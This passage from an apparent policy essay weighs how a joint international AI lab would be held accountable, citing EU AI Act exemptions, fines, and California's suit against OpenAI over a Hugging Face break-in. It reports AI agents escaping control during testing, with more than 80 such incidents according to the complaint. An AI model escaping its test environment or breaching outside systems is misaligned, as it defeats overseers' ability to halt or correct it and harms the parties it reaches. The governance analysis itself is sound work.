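| Trains or tests a model before putting it on the market | Mostly no |
| Publishes a research model's weights free of charge | Unclear |

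The national security exemption applies regardless of who does the work. If a company, university or shared lab built a system for a defence ministry, the Act would not apply as long as the system was used only for defence. It would apply if the police later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A partner state could therefore exempt its version of a jointly built model by using it only for military purposes, unless the lab's statutes required the other members' consent.

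The exemption for testing would matter most for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. It does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so a model that escapes from a closed test would probably still be exempt. The Act partly closes this gap for models that reach the market, because developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that come from development. A lab that never sells a model might never come under that duty.

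Publishing weights is the hardest case to classify. Under the Act, a product supplied free of charge can count as being on the market, but only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A non-profit lab that published weights as open science could argue that its work was not commercial and that it had built the model solely for research. If that argument succeeded, the release would escape rules that apply to a paid chatbot, even though published weights cannot be recalled. The Commission could argue that a lab is commercial enough to be covered if it has companies among its partners and was set up partly to create new businesses.

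Public bodies may also face smaller penalties. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine its own public bodies. A Joint Undertaking would be an EU body, and EU bodies can be fined at most €1.5 million for breaking the Act's bans, while companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A lab with no sales could be fined at most €15 million, about 1.5% of EFAI's initial funding.

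### California's suit against OpenAI

A private company has fewer ways to avoid accountability. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit names both the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints its directors. California is therefore pursuing both the company that ran the tests and the foundation that has control rights over it.

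The suit relies on two general laws, neither of which mentions AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, objects to the way OpenAI developed and tested its models. California does not need to show that OpenAI had released them, so the suit covers conduct before release, which the AI Act largely leaves out.

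The state's investigation also brought out information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. But the state's powers to investigate had limits. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the office's complaint that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

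No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to its technical report, an independent report it commissioned and published, and stronger safeguards.

The fines might be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be

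80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a far larger figure by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Bonta's other requests probably matter more. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A judge who agreed would be making some of the upstream decisions that a shareholder cannot control, such as when testing may go ahead and with what monitoring.

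California already had some influence over OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists among OpenAI's concessions promises to put safety first and to stay in California. Besides its apparent benefits for jobs and taxes, the promise to stay makes it harder for the company to move away from the courts and officials that supervise it. The partners in a joint lab would benefit from fixing its location for the same reason.

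If the same break-in had come from a treaty organisation, the organisation could have claimed immunity before a judge looked at the evidence. Treaties commonly protect such organisations' files too, so there might have been no subpoena. If the federal government had run the lab, California would probably have needed its consent to sue. If California had owned a tenth of OpenAI, its attorney general could still have acted, as French prosecutors did against Airbus.

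The suit also shows the weakness of relying on courts. It came about four months after the break-in, and Bonta's office says OpenAI had ignored warning signs in the weeks before. A judge can order compensation or better monitoring, but a joint lab would need its own stop authority to end an attack in progress.

### The case for dividing authority

Despite these gaps, divided authority has an advantage over putting one body in charge, because it keeps a single government or company from acting alone. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits, the company could refuse because it was separate from the state. When the American regulator was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, China and Europe did not have to wait for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that in AI as a whole, laboratories, governments, investors and customers each have some power of their own and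 can watch one another.

In those examples, each body could act on its own authority. EASA can ground an aircraft without asking the governments that own shares in Airbus, and French inspectors can hold up a weld without a vote of ITER's Council. The four members in the voting example share one power, and under consensus none of them can use it without the others. Dividing authority and sharing a decision among more partners both add people who can say no, but when the decision is shared, some of them will block a stop.

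A joint lab could use both kinds of division. It could require broad agreement to release a model, and let several separate bodies, such as a licensing regulator, an outside supervisor and a member state, each order a halt. No single government could then release a model or keep a dangerous one running. It makes sense to accept more mistaken halts than mistaken open-weight releases, because a mistaken halt usually wastes time and money, while an open-weight release is permanent.

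The argument for giving a state the power to halt a model is weaker when hospitals or power companies already use the model, because switching it off could also hurt people. It is also weaker if governments use halts against each other. The American order of June 2026 made Anthropic suspend two models worldwide, including in countries that had no say in the order, and a state with the power to halt a shared lab's models could do the same to its partners. The rules on how long a halt lasts, who reviews it and what reasons the state must publish are therefore almost as important as the power itself.
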